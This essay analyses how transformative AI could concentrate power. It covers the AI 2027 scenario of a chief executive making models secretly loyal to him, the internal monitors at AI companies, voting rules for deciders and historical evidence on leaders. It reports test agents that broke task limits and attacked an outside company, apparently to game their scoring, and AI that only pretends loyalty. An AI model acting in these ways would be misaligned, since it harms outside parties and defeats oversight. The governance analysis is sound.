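The story depends on four assumptions, which are separate from the condition on the probability:

- Developers can give AI the goals they intend.
- Checking which goals an AI has is harder, so nobody notices the takeover in time.
- One company and one country have a commanding lead.
- The chief executive wants power and takes the opportunity.

The AI Futures Project admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, since developers who can't tell what goals a model has will struggle to know whether they have given it the right ones. It also thinks the first may well be false.

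In the scenario, the chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He uses an AI that no one else monitors to make the company's next models secretly loyal to him. The president later creates an oversight committee that votes on the company's decisions, but its members rely on models that already serve the chief executive. Although he formally has only one vote among several, he in effect decides alone. The president eventually becomes a figurehead.

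Even this chief executive needs a few employees at the start to give him access he lacks, though they don't know what he wants it for. A more careful company would have required several people to authorise such access, and any of them might have stopped him by asking questions. The AI Futures Project thinks a government that took the danger seriously could prevent this kind of takeover, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from developing its own goals. It recommends early transparency, followed by tamper-proof monitoring of everyone at the company.

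People at the AI companies have long worried about this. The AI Futures Project quotes an old email, which came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Ilya Sutskever warned against a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

### How much of the work people still do

The best public evidence on whether AI is replacing implementers comes from AI companies, which are automating their own research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts under close human direction.

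Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, full autonomy would mean finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, developing and testing a solution, and putting it into use, all without human involvement. Anthropic based its measurements on internal records, including Slack messages, so they depend on how the company classified its own work.

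A supervisor can still refuse, but only if she notices that something is wrong. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, mostly for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. The few employees who read those cases, and whoever decides what the monitors look for, may now be better placed to catch an improper order than most of the company's engineers.

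An outside review suggests that people are still essential to AI research. Anthropic let Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI models, study its internal data and interview staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR concluded the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a wide plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. But according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not replacements. It also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more.

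Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details would have shown competitors how to go faster.

OpenAI's figures also show that its agents often still need human help. In September the company said it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Not every intervention gives someone a veto, since a person who corrects a mistake in a program may not know what the program is for.

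The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code reviewers have become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Reviewers have some power because they can hold up a change they don't understand, but these delays also give the company a strong reason to automate their work next.

The trend could leave few people in charge even if AI never becomes fully autonomous. The Decoder describes one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which people still control the direction but companies of 100 do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At the lower figure, a company would have 99% fewer people who might object.

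The evidence from 2026 therefore supports the argument that AI companies are starting to need less human labour for each piece of research. It doesn't show that they can do without their staff, and we can infer little from it about armies or government departments. Writing code is unusually easy to automate because a computer can often check the result. Replacing a battalion would require both robots that can do a soldier's work and commanders willing to rely on them.

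### Could AI refuse?

AI systems might also refuse orders that the people they replaced would have refused. AI 2027 argues that if developers can make AI loyal to particular people, they can very likely make it loyal to the law. In a constitutional crisis, military systems could follow their best interpretation of the law, or stay out and leave the matter to human soldiers. Research systems could help with almost everything but refuse to help anyone secretly change the goals of future models.

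A system like that could be more dependable than human subordinates in some ways. It would have no job or family to fear for. Thousands of copies could also refuse together without first finding out what the others would do, which is often the hardest part for people. But copies of one model can all make the same mistake, and someone could remove every refusal by retraining the model, whereas a leader who wanted to change the minds of 40 officers would have to deal with each of them.

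Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend rules that don't rely entirely on one model's judgement. No single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders should pass through several officials or need several senior approvals, possibly with a judge able to block them. Armies should also use AI from several independent companies to design their systems, so that one hidden loyalty or security flaw doesn't affect them all. Under these rules, some people could still veto orders even after AI had replaced most of those who carry them out. A leader could still try to repeal the rules, but she would have to do it openly, while other people still had the power to object.

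### Rivals and factories

Competitors with similar AI could check a leader who no longer needed human help. In March 2026, four companies were within 25 points of one another on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic had 1,503 points and OpenAI had 1,481. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. No company had the commanding lead that the chief-executive scenario assumes.

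But Arena measures which answers people prefer, not skill at hacking or designing weapons, and it can't rank models that companies keep to themselves. A small lead might also grow quickly if one company automated its research first. Rivals are a better check on a chief executive than on a president, who may have power over all the companies in his country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, which would leave some of them outside any one president's control.

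Data centres, power stations and factories also need people to build and run them. Kokotajlo expects physical infrastructure to be the main obstacle once AI can match people at mental work, according to Rodriguez. Even in AI 2027, which assumes extremely fast progress, human workers still install equipment in the robot factories after superintelligence arrives. AI 2027 estimates that converting a tenth of American car factories might produce 100,000 robots a month. At that rate, building a hypothetical force of one million robots would take ten months, and other people would probably notice it during that time.

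This physical dependence gives other people time, but it protects them only if they understand what they are helping to build. The workers in AI 2027 follow step-by-step instructions from AI systems that watch them through cameras. They could build a weapon without knowing it, as most workers on the Manhattan Project did. A data centre may likewise depend on a power-station crew who don't know what its models are doing. If the crew went on strike, they would also cut off hospitals and homes unless they could disconnect the data centre alone.

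Leaders who already hold office may not need factories. A president could use AI to enforce existing laws selectively against opponents, or to replace officials who might refuse to do so. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think cheap AI labour would let governments use legal powers they now lack the staff to exercise. The reply about factories is therefore stronger against a company executive trying to build an army than against a head of state who already has one.

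### AI that goes beyond its orders

The argument so far assumes that AI does what its leaders want, but the incidents of 2026 give good reason to doubt this. While OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was supposed to keep about 1,200 agents isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

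Apparently nobody decided to attack Hugging Face. Somebody at OpenAI had decided to run the test, but there is no sign that anyone there chose the target. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack, and in September it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story.

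Problems like this may appear only when a system gains more freedom or capability. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, told Fortune (2026) that it would be "insane" to let AI improve itself and hand over the controls if it wasn't clearly aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. If a leader replaced her staff with AI that wasn't clearly aligned, she would no longer depend on people who might refuse her orders, but the AI might go beyond what she ordered.

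The risk that an AI is only pretending to be loyal could deter a would-be dictator. The AI Futures Project points out that a chief executive using loyal AI to take power would look the same from outside as an AI using him and planning to discard him later. He couldn't reliably tell either, if nobody could inspect the AI's goals. But an overconfident leader might try anyway. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a coup with untrustworthy AI could succeed for a while, until the AI took power itself.

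The incidents are also weaker evidence of disloyalty than they may seem. METR thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, so they apparently broke the task's limits while trying to do well at it. An ambitious leader might find that useful, since a system that ignores limits to reach a goal may also ignore the law to reach hers. Unreliable AI does reduce a leader's control, but it doesn't give anyone else a veto.

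### Why it matters whom the AI obeys

Laws, contracts and conscience all affect whether people carry out a leader's decisions, but whether an AI does so depends largely on what its developer trained it to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems would matter much more if those systems could build their own successors. The rules a company trains into one model could then affect every later one.

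If a company publishes the rule for whose orders its AI follows, outsiders can make a first count of the people who direct it. If the rule puts the chief executive's orders above everything else, she alone decides whatever the AI can do without other people's help. If the AI must refuse certain orders unless three directors have approved them, she needs three other people for those orders. Outside testers can also give the model such orders to check whether it follows the rule, which is much harder if they don't know the rule.

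OpenAI's revised Model Spec makes the company's own intent one of those its models should follow. Someone has to express that intent, though, and the document leaves open who can speak to the model as OpenAI and who decides what OpenAI intends when its executives disagree. Those people have power that the document doesn't reveal. A rule also has to cover the models that staff use internally, since a chief executive planning to abuse AI wouldn't need to use the public version.

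Anyone who can change the rule without other people's approval can also remove any limit it contains. In the invented company, agents could refuse to attack outside computers unless three directors approved, and this limit would work even if the agents had replaced all four engineers. But if the chief executive could have the agents retrained without anyone else's approval, she could remove the directors' veto. In AI 2027, such a change requires the approval of every member of the committee. A company could adopt a similar requirement while it still depends on engineers who can refuse to make the change without the required approval.

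## How do the number of deciders and their voting rule change the risk?

In AI 2027's fictional committee, all ten to twenty members must agree before anyone can change whom the AI obeys. If any member could make that change alone, the committee would be more dangerous than a single ruler, because it would take only one bad member. The number of deciders is therefore little help in judging the risk without the *decision rule*, meaning how many of them must agree before the institution acts.

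### The same five people under different rules

Suppose each decider would back an abusive use of AI with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Nobody knows the real probability. The 0.1 and most of the other probabilities below are invented only to illustrate how the voting rules differ.

A single ruler would commit the abuse 10% of the time. If any one of five people can act, the abuse happens unless all five decline. They all decline with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the risk is 41%. If all five must agree, the risk is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. Under majority rule, at least three have to back the abuse. There are ten possible groups of exactly three backers, each with probability 0.1³ × 0.9², which gives 0.81% in total. Adding the chances of four or five backers brings the risk to about 0.9%.

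The risk from the same five people is thus about 41,000 times higher under the loosest rule than under the strictest. Adding deciders can raise or lower the risk, depending on the rule. With twelve deciders, the risk rises to 72% if any one can act, but falls to 0.005% if seven must agree.

Strict rules also block good decisions. Suppose each person would approve a good action with probability 0.9:

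| Approvals needed | Abusive use goes ahead | Good action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One person deciding alone | 10% | 90% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.999% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 92% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring all five approvals instead of four prevents very few abuses and blocks another third of good actions. If good and abusive proposals were equally common, the stricter rule would be worthwhile only if one abuse did more than 729 times as much harm as losing one good action. An ordinary product release falls far short of that threshold, but a decision that could give someone permanent power might meet it. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the most obvious way to run a superintelligence project would probably give its governing board the final say, even over changes to the AI's constitution. Unanimity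 is easiest to justify for those changes.

Requiring unanimity makes it harder to stop a dangerous AI system that is already running. If all five members must agree to shut it down, they will do so only 59% of the time. A group can avoid this by requiring four approvals to start something and letting any one member stop it. However, this would lead to needless stoppages 41% of the time if each member wrongly wanted to stop with probability 0.1. A company can usually tolerate a delayed training run, but not the loss of its defences during an attack.

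### When everyone means well

Letting any one decider act alone is dangerous even when all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone but misjudge it in different ways. If each can act alone, the most optimistic person's estimate determines whether the act happens. When each of *N* people would wrongly approve a harmful act with probability *p*, someone goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In their example, the act does one unit of harm and people's errors are typically about that size, so each person wrongly approves 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%.

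Few charters would let each of five people launch an attack alone, but people can have this kind of unilateral power without a charter. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did, with disastrous results for farmland. Similarly, if ten AI companies can each release a dangerous model, whether one is released depends on the most optimistic company.

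Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person should ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour. In a version of their model with four people, where good and bad acts are equally likely, each person should act only if the act looks at least one unit better than doing nothing. This takes more self-discipline than most people have, so a vote may be more practical. The result of a majority vote depends on the middle estimate, not the extremes. In their five-person model, it did almost as well as someone who knew the truth.

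Who gets to vote matters, though. People who thought the act was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it. A vote among companies able to build superintelligence would exclude any company that had decided not to try.

Vetoes create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person decides. With errors of the same size, five veto holders would have a 58% chance of blocking an act that does one unit of good.

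A rule against acting alone would also have discouraged some people whom many now admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues accept that people who defied their peers may have done more good than harm, but suspect that the successes are easier to remember. It is reasonable to have looser rules for whistleblowing than for attacks, because whistleblowing usually gives others a chance to decide, while an attack takes that chance away. An AI company could sensibly let any employee alert a regulator but require several people to approve an attack.

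### When five people count as one

The figures for majority rule and unanimity depend heavily on the assumption that people decide independently. If all five instead follow their leader half the time and decide independently otherwise, the majority risk is half of 10% plus half of 0.9%, or about 5.4%. Under unanimity the risk rises from 0.001% to 5%, so requiring everyone's agreement is hardly safer than requiring three people's. Even if they follow the leader only a tenth of the time, the majority risk doubles to 1.8%. The Banzhaf index doesn't allow for this dependence.

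One cause of dependence among deciders is that a single person chose them. If a leader who wants to abuse AI can find five people who will agree to it, the voting rule makes no difference, and the risk is the 10% chance of having such a leader. The leader can leave out the people most likely to object, and so doesn't have to threaten anyone. Co-opted directors are a weak check for this reason, as was the committee Attlee picked to approve the British bomb.

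Shared ideology can make a committee more dangerous than one person. Suppose members of one political faction in eight would each back the abuse with a probability of 80%, and members of the other seven never would. A single decider chosen at random from all the factions would back it with a probability of 10%. If all five members of a committee come from the same randomly chosen faction, the probability that a majority backs it is 11.8%. A committee from the dangerous faction would approve the abuse 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a single member, because the majority can outvote the occasional member with doubts.

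The classic argument for large groups is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters choose between two options, and each is independently right more than half the time, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 68% of the time with five voters and about 98% of the time with 101. But if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote with 101 voters is right about 2% of the time. Shared information can make votes less independent, even among people who never meet.

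The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why real groups rarely do as well as Condorcet's theorem predicts. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but a lying witness can still mislead all of them. Suppose a board relies on briefings from the chief executive that are accurate 90% of the time. Each director judges correctly 70% of the time after an accurate briefing, but only 30% after a misleading one. Adding directors makes the majority more likely to follow the briefing, whether or not it is accurate, so a board of any size can't be right more than 90% of the time.

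One director with her own source of information could reduce the risk more than ten who read the same papers. The secret surveillance programme changed after a few more lawyers could examine its legal basis for themselves. A committee whose members all consult one AI model has the same weakness as a board that relies on one briefing, and the weakness is worse if the model is secretly loyal to somebody.

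### What later tests found about groupthink

In 1971 the psychologist Irving Janis offered another explanation for why members of a group make the same mistake. He argued that they can value agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives, which he called *groupthink*. He developed the theory from four disasters, including the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and contrasted them with two successes, including the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He thought the most important cause was cohesion, or how closely the members were bound together.

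*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed 11 laboratory studies and found little support for that part of the theory. The evidence against directive leaders was much more consistent. Groups whose leader pushed a particular solution usually considered fewer options. In one of these experiments, by Carrie Leana, groups tended to adopt a preference that their leader stated early, although members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups agreed with their leaders. Their behavior was much like that of the five deciders who follow their leader half the time.

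Historical research supports this. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared ten government decisions and found that faults in a group's structure and procedures predicted groupthink, but cohesion didn't. But they took their descriptions of each group from published accounts, whose writers knew how the decisions had turned out and may have looked harder for flaws in the failures.

Critics doubt that groupthink is a single condition. An article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, finds no empirical support for the idea that highly cohesive groups produce a particular set of faults. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, notes that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables. But the finding about leaders doesn't depend on the rest of the theory, and it suggests that having the chief executive speak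 last would be an easy precaution.

In one experiment that Esser reviewed, groups that had to be unanimous made poorer decisions than groups that used majority rule. This is only one study, but a unanimity rule puts pressure on the last person who disagrees. In another experiment, people who expected to answer for their decision took fewer risks and shared influence more evenly. An AI company could get some of this benefit by recording each committee member's vote and reasons for someone outside the group to read.

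### More people who can bargain

So far, having more deciders has helped mainly by making it harder to act. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill give a different reason to spread power. They think few people would adopt the right moral views even after much reflection, but a minority who did could still achieve a lot by trading with everyone else. Suppose most people want a comfortable human civilisation and care little about distant galaxies, while a few want to use the whole universe as well as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the rest, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

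A deal like this is possible only if some of the people in power hold the right views, and Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that this is less likely when power is concentrated. If one person in 10,000 held those views and would act on them, the chance of finding at least one such person would be 0.05% among five randomly chosen people and 63% among 10,000.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* develops this into a rough model and estimates that the best number of power-holders is between 10,000 and a million. If any one of them could destroy everything, the best number is about 10,000, because beyond that the danger of including a destroyer outweighs the benefit of more variety. The arithmetic is the same as in the unilateralist's curse. Adding people helps if one good person can act without the others' permission, but hurts if one bad person can.

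These numbers are guesses about how common saints and destroyers are, so we can't use them to decide how many people should control an AI. The model also assumes that power-holders differ as much as people picked at random from around the world. A group that had seized power together would probably be much more alike, so it would offer less variety than its size suggests. The more relevant estimate for a small committee is that going from one person to between ten and a hundred brings most of the benefit of having equals who challenge one's values. A lone dictator may hear only from people who depend on him and are afraid to argue.

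Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* points out that the strong get more of what they want from bargaining, so people with good values but little power may gain little. Threats could do more damage. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from someone who does.

Majority rule can prevent these deals altogether, because a majority can ban something that only a minority values. Adding a person with better values to a committee may therefore not help if she loses every vote, since she has nothing to offer the others. To bargain, she needs a veto or some resources that the majority can't take away.

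## If a few people decide everywhere, does the type of institution still matter?

In the voting examples, every decider was equally likely to back an abuse. Real leaders differ a great deal in this, which suggests a simple argument that the type of institution hardly matters.

Suppose a president, a chief executive and the leader of a consortium's strongest member would each decide alone how to use transformative AI. The president's legislature finds out too late, the company's board knows only what the chief executive tells it, and the other members of the consortium can't stop an ally who already has what he needs. If the president would abuse the AI with a probability of 20% and the chief executive with a probability of 2%, abuse is ten times as likely in the government as in the company, regardless of their formal rules. Anyone choosing between institutions should therefore compare the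 people likely to run them.

Even if a few people decide everywhere, the type of institution is irrelevant only if we can tell in advance who those people will be and how they will behave, and if the institution affects neither.

### Leaders who died in office

An individual leader's effect is hard to measure because leaders often lose power when the economy is doing badly, and it might then have recovered under anyone. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since these deaths came at essentially random times. Their data covered national leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded 28 who were assassinated, because an assassin may be reacting to conditions in the country, and could measure the change in economic growth for 57 of the remaining 77.

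For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after. Growth varies a lot anyway, so they tested whether it changed more around a death than it normally did in that country. The squared changes were on average 31% larger than chance would produce. Annual growth in these countries typically varied by about 6 percentage points, which makes the leader's effect about 6 × √(0.31/5), or 1.5 percentage points a year. This is the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average, which roughly means better than 84% of the others. Over ten years, such a leader would make a country about 16% richer than an average leader would.

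The effect was 2.1 points a year among autocrats, while Jones and Olken could detect none in democracies. Among autocracies, it was particularly strong in countries without political parties and undetectable where parties existed, and it was much stronger where there was no legislature. One man presumably made the final decisions in most of these countries, but the institutions around him still affected how much it mattered who he was.

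On average, economic growth neither rose nor fell after a leader died. In China it averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% afterwards, but other autocrats who died had been good for growth. An unconstrained ruler is therefore a bigger gamble, and comparing the individuals is most useful where institutions are weakest, though that is no reason to prefer weak institutions.

Jones and Olken couldn't establish which feature of democracy matters. Democratic leaders may face tighter limits, voters may choose people who resemble their predecessors, or bad leaders may lose office sooner. All of these are effects of the institution, so the argument for ignoring institutions fails whichever is right. A more serious limitation is that growth depends on thousands of decisions over many years, so an American president might have no detectable effect on it and still be able to order a nuclear strike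 alone. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders' deaths, but wars may have been too rare in their data to reveal one.

It is also hard to tell which leaders are good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated the effect of every national leader since 1950 on economic growth and found that few had a statistically significant one. If economists can't reliably pick out good leaders from their full records, predicting what a chief executive would do with powers nobody has ever had will be harder still. Some comparison is possible, though, since growth is very noisy and a history of lying or revenge probably reveals more about how someone would use power, but nobody can know that one person's risk of misusing it is 20% and another's is 2%.

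People may also change once they have power. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the dangers of a single dominant AI project, suggests that power corrupts mainly by insulating people from social pressure. Most of us behave decently partly because we depend on others who are about as powerful as we are, and someone with overwhelmingly capable AI might not depend on others in that way. The essay offers no data for this, but if it is right, a person's behaviour while running an ordinary company is a poor guide to how they would behave with such AI.

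### Autocrats who answer to a few insiders

The political scientist Jessica Weeks compared autocracies with one another in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014). The public can't vote out the leader in any of them, so the comparison shows what accountability does when only a few people have power. Weeks calls a regime a *machine* if civilian insiders can remove a civilian leader, and a *junta* if officers can remove a military one. A leader whom no such group can remove is a *boss* if civilian and a *strongman* if military.

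Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) summarise and criticise her findings in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*. Bosses and strongmen started military disputes significantly more often than democracies and machines. They were also more likely to lose, and more likely to stay in office if they lost. Machines started disputes about as often as democracies and were just as likely to win. Juntas started more disputes than machines but weren't clearly more likely to win or lose wars.

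Weeks's explanation is that leaders avoid fights they might lose when their colleagues would dismiss them for losing. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), she adds that regimes without this check tend to select leaders who are personally more willing to use force. On this evidence, a few unelected insiders can make a leader roughly as cautious about starting conflicts as voters can. A few people hold power in each of these regimes, so the size of the group can't explain why the regimes differ.

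This caution holds only on average. Weeks counts the Soviet Union under Nikita Khrushchev as a machine, yet Khrushchev put nuclear missiles in Cuba. His colleagues had the power to remove him, but they didn't use it until two years later.

Insiders can also push a leader towards danger. Alexander Downes, one of the reviewers, objects that Weeks overlooks civilian governments that depend on a powerful military, such as imperial Japan. Officers there could threaten leaders who resisted their aggressive plans, or start fighting without clear approval. A similar problem could arise in an AI company if investors or staff dismissed a chief executive for being too careful. The effect of insiders' power to remove a leader therefore depends on what they would remove her for.

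Another reviewer, Alex Weisiger, suggests that something outside the theory, such as Communist ideology, might explain the results. He notes that some dictatorships, including the Persian Gulf monarchies, don't fit neatly into Weeks's categories. Countries with dangerous neighbours might also be more likely both to accept an unconstrained ruler and to fight.

China illustrates why labels such as "government" and "company" aren't enough to tell how constrained a leader is. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's profile of Jessica Weeks gives Mao as an example of an unchecked ruler, while her book generally classes China after 1976 as a "machine". The same party governed throughout, but Mao's successors had to answer to their colleagues. Such constraints can also be removed, as in 2018, when China abolished the limit on presidential terms, one of the rules that had restrained its leader.

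### What the institution decides for its few deciders

An institution's rules affect who reaches the top. Voters choose an American president after a long public campaign. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei helped found the companies they run, and the public had no say in choosing them. A consortium's leaders are whoever the voters in its member countries elect, so one ambitious person would struggle to fill all the seats with friends. These differences will matter more as AI improves because, as *AI centralization and the One Ring* warns, an organisation that expects great power may attract people who want it.

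The rules also determine who comes next. Donald Trump can't be elected president again, so anyone who supports or opposes a government project because they trust or distrust him must also account for a successor whom nobody can yet name. A chief executive can stay for decades, and one who controls most of the shareholders' votes can effectively choose her own replacement. A consortium's members change their leaders at different times, so a new leader would usually join others who remember what the project promised.

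A government can enforce secrecy more forcefully than a company can, because it can classify its project and prosecute people who reveal it. A company can dismiss or sue employees who leak, but courts and legislative committees can still demand its documents. A consortium's staff answer to several governments, each of which can send its own experts to inspect the project if the consortium's rules allow it.

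The type of institution also affects whom outsiders can hold responsible. If a company's AI injures people, they can sue the company. Voters can punish a president for what a government project does, but foreigners can't. In a consortium, each government can blame the others, and international organisations often have some legal immunity. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to businesses, didn't have absolute immunity from a suit by Indian farmers and fishermen over a power plant it had financed. Lower courts dismissed the case anyway, because the conduct at issue had taken place in India.

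### Who can stop the institution from outside

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI gained so large a lead that it became a world government in practice. Forethought thinks a company is the least likely type of project to get that far, because the government it operates under starts with much greater military power, can monitor the company, and can seize it or threaten to.

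Nobody has that kind of authority over a government project. Other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply components for making chips, unless they received a copy of the model. These threats would be weaker against a broad consortium, which would have more military power and fewer potential enemies outside it, and might include every country needed to make advanced chips. Adding members therefore reduces the number of people who could resist the project from outside, even as it gives more people a veto within it.

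Even so, Forethought prefers a government project to a private one, and several governments to one. By default, a company's AI would obey its chief executive or follow the company's own governance rules, which nobody designed or tested for controlling political power. The chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it, or start ignoring it once she had AGI. Forethought also expects the government to take over a successful company anyway, probably in a hurry and without allies. If several governments were in charge, the others could oppose any one that became more authoritarian. Forethought would limit membership to democracies, partly because the United States is unlikely to give up enough power for every country to have a say. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which support for rule by a strong leader or the military was lower in the countries most likely to join than across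 all 24. These reasons apply if one project might come to rule the world, and Forethought doesn't claim that they settle which design is best overall.

If a state seizes a company, the danger of one person controlling the AI remains, because a president replaces the chief executive and then has both the AI and the army. A state that merely withholds permission is a better check, because an abuse then requires both leaders' support. If each had a 10% chance of backing it and they decided independently, the risk would be 1%, compared with 10% for the president alone. But a president who can threaten to seize the company can probably pressure its chief executive into agreeing, so the real risk would be higher.

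Protecting companies from seizure might preserve some of that independence. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* recommends reducing the risk of expropriation and strengthening corporate governance. But protections against an abusive president also shield the company from a responsible one. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* describes the proposal as a workable compromise for a transitional period rather than a way of governing superintelligence.

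### One Western project or several?

Merging the leading Western projects into one would remove the check that competitors provide. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether the benefits would outweigh that loss.

The main benefit is that the merged companies would no longer race one another, so they could spend more time on safety. Pooling their computing power might also extend the American lead over China, which would give the United States more room to slow down later. A single project would have fewer security systems for spies to attack and more money to defend them.

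Each of these benefits is uncertain. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the model. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, and politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it hard to pause. Regulation could also reduce racing between separate companies. And competition sometimes improves safety by giving companies a reason to look for faults in one another's systems.

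A single project would be dangerous because it would concentrate power. It would have no Western rivals with the skill and incentive to expose wrongdoing, so it could more easily keep the best systems to itself or give a model a secret loyalty. It would also work more closely with the president. The project's founders could require it to sell access widely and accept outside oversight, but a government could later drop those rules. Competing companies have a more durable incentive to share access because they have to sell good products to survive.

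Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, though it is very unsure. It would change its mind if, for instance, separate projects couldn't protect their models from theft. It puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for safety, but only if a single project would slow down.

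Forethought disputes the argument that training will become too expensive for several companies to do separately, making a merger inevitable. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, two projects could split the revenue and both still cover their costs. Antitrust law also discourages monopoly. Forethought's later preference for a multilateral project is compatible with this view, because it concerns what kind of project should come first, not whether to merge all the others into it.

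Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of a single project, or of several projects, is larger than the difference between having one project and having several. In its example of a good single project, the project only trains and tests models, then shares models nearly as good as its best with many companies, which adapt them and sell access. In its example of several well-governed projects, a central body must approve the training of any significantly more capable AI. Both arrangements have many companies and one powerful gatekeeper. Who can appoint and dismiss that gatekeeper may matter more than whether the arrangement is called one project or several.

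### The three types compared

The table compares a government project in a democracy, a private company and a consortium of governments. Entries in italics are inferences about transformative AI, because no government or consortium projects of this kind are known to exist. The other entries describe existing rules or patterns in the historical evidence.

| | Government project | Company | Consortium |
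|---|---|---|---|
| Deciders | The president or prime minister, or the officials who control what they know | The chief executive, or the team handling the matter | *The strongest member's leader for most decisions, several leaders for reserved ones* |
| Veto holders | Courts and legislators, if they learn in time | The board or its safety committee, mainly over releases | *Other members' leaders, if the staff need their approval first* |
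| Implementers | Soldiers and officials; *also engineers from AI companies* | Engineers, many of whom could join a competitor | *A contractor's engineers and staff from several countries* |
| Removal | Elections every few years; impeachment or a party revolt sooner | The board, unless the chief executive controls most votes | Each country can remove only its own leader |
| Outside checks | Voters and the press; *rival states, through threats or chip supplies* | The host government, courts, customers and competitors | *Non-members, with less leverage than against one country* |

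On this evidence, a company has the strongest outside checks, and a consortium could have the strongest inside ones. A government project has the best-tested rules for replacing its leader, but it also has the most power to ignore those rules.

### Which of these differences would survive AI?

The insiders Weeks describes could restrain a leader only because they could remove him. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, his guards answered to one of the plotters. If AI systems that obeyed only Khrushchev had replaced those guards, nobody could have enforced the vote to remove him. Nor could anyone enforce a board's dismissal or a court's judgment against a leader with such systems.

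AI could make individual leaders matter more. Jones and Olken found no leader effect in the poorest countries, even among autocrats, and speculate that leaders of weak or failed states could not influence much. An AI workforce could give a leader the capacity those states lacked. It could also weaken the limits that seem to make democratic leaders more interchangeable, if those limits depend on officials who might refuse orders.

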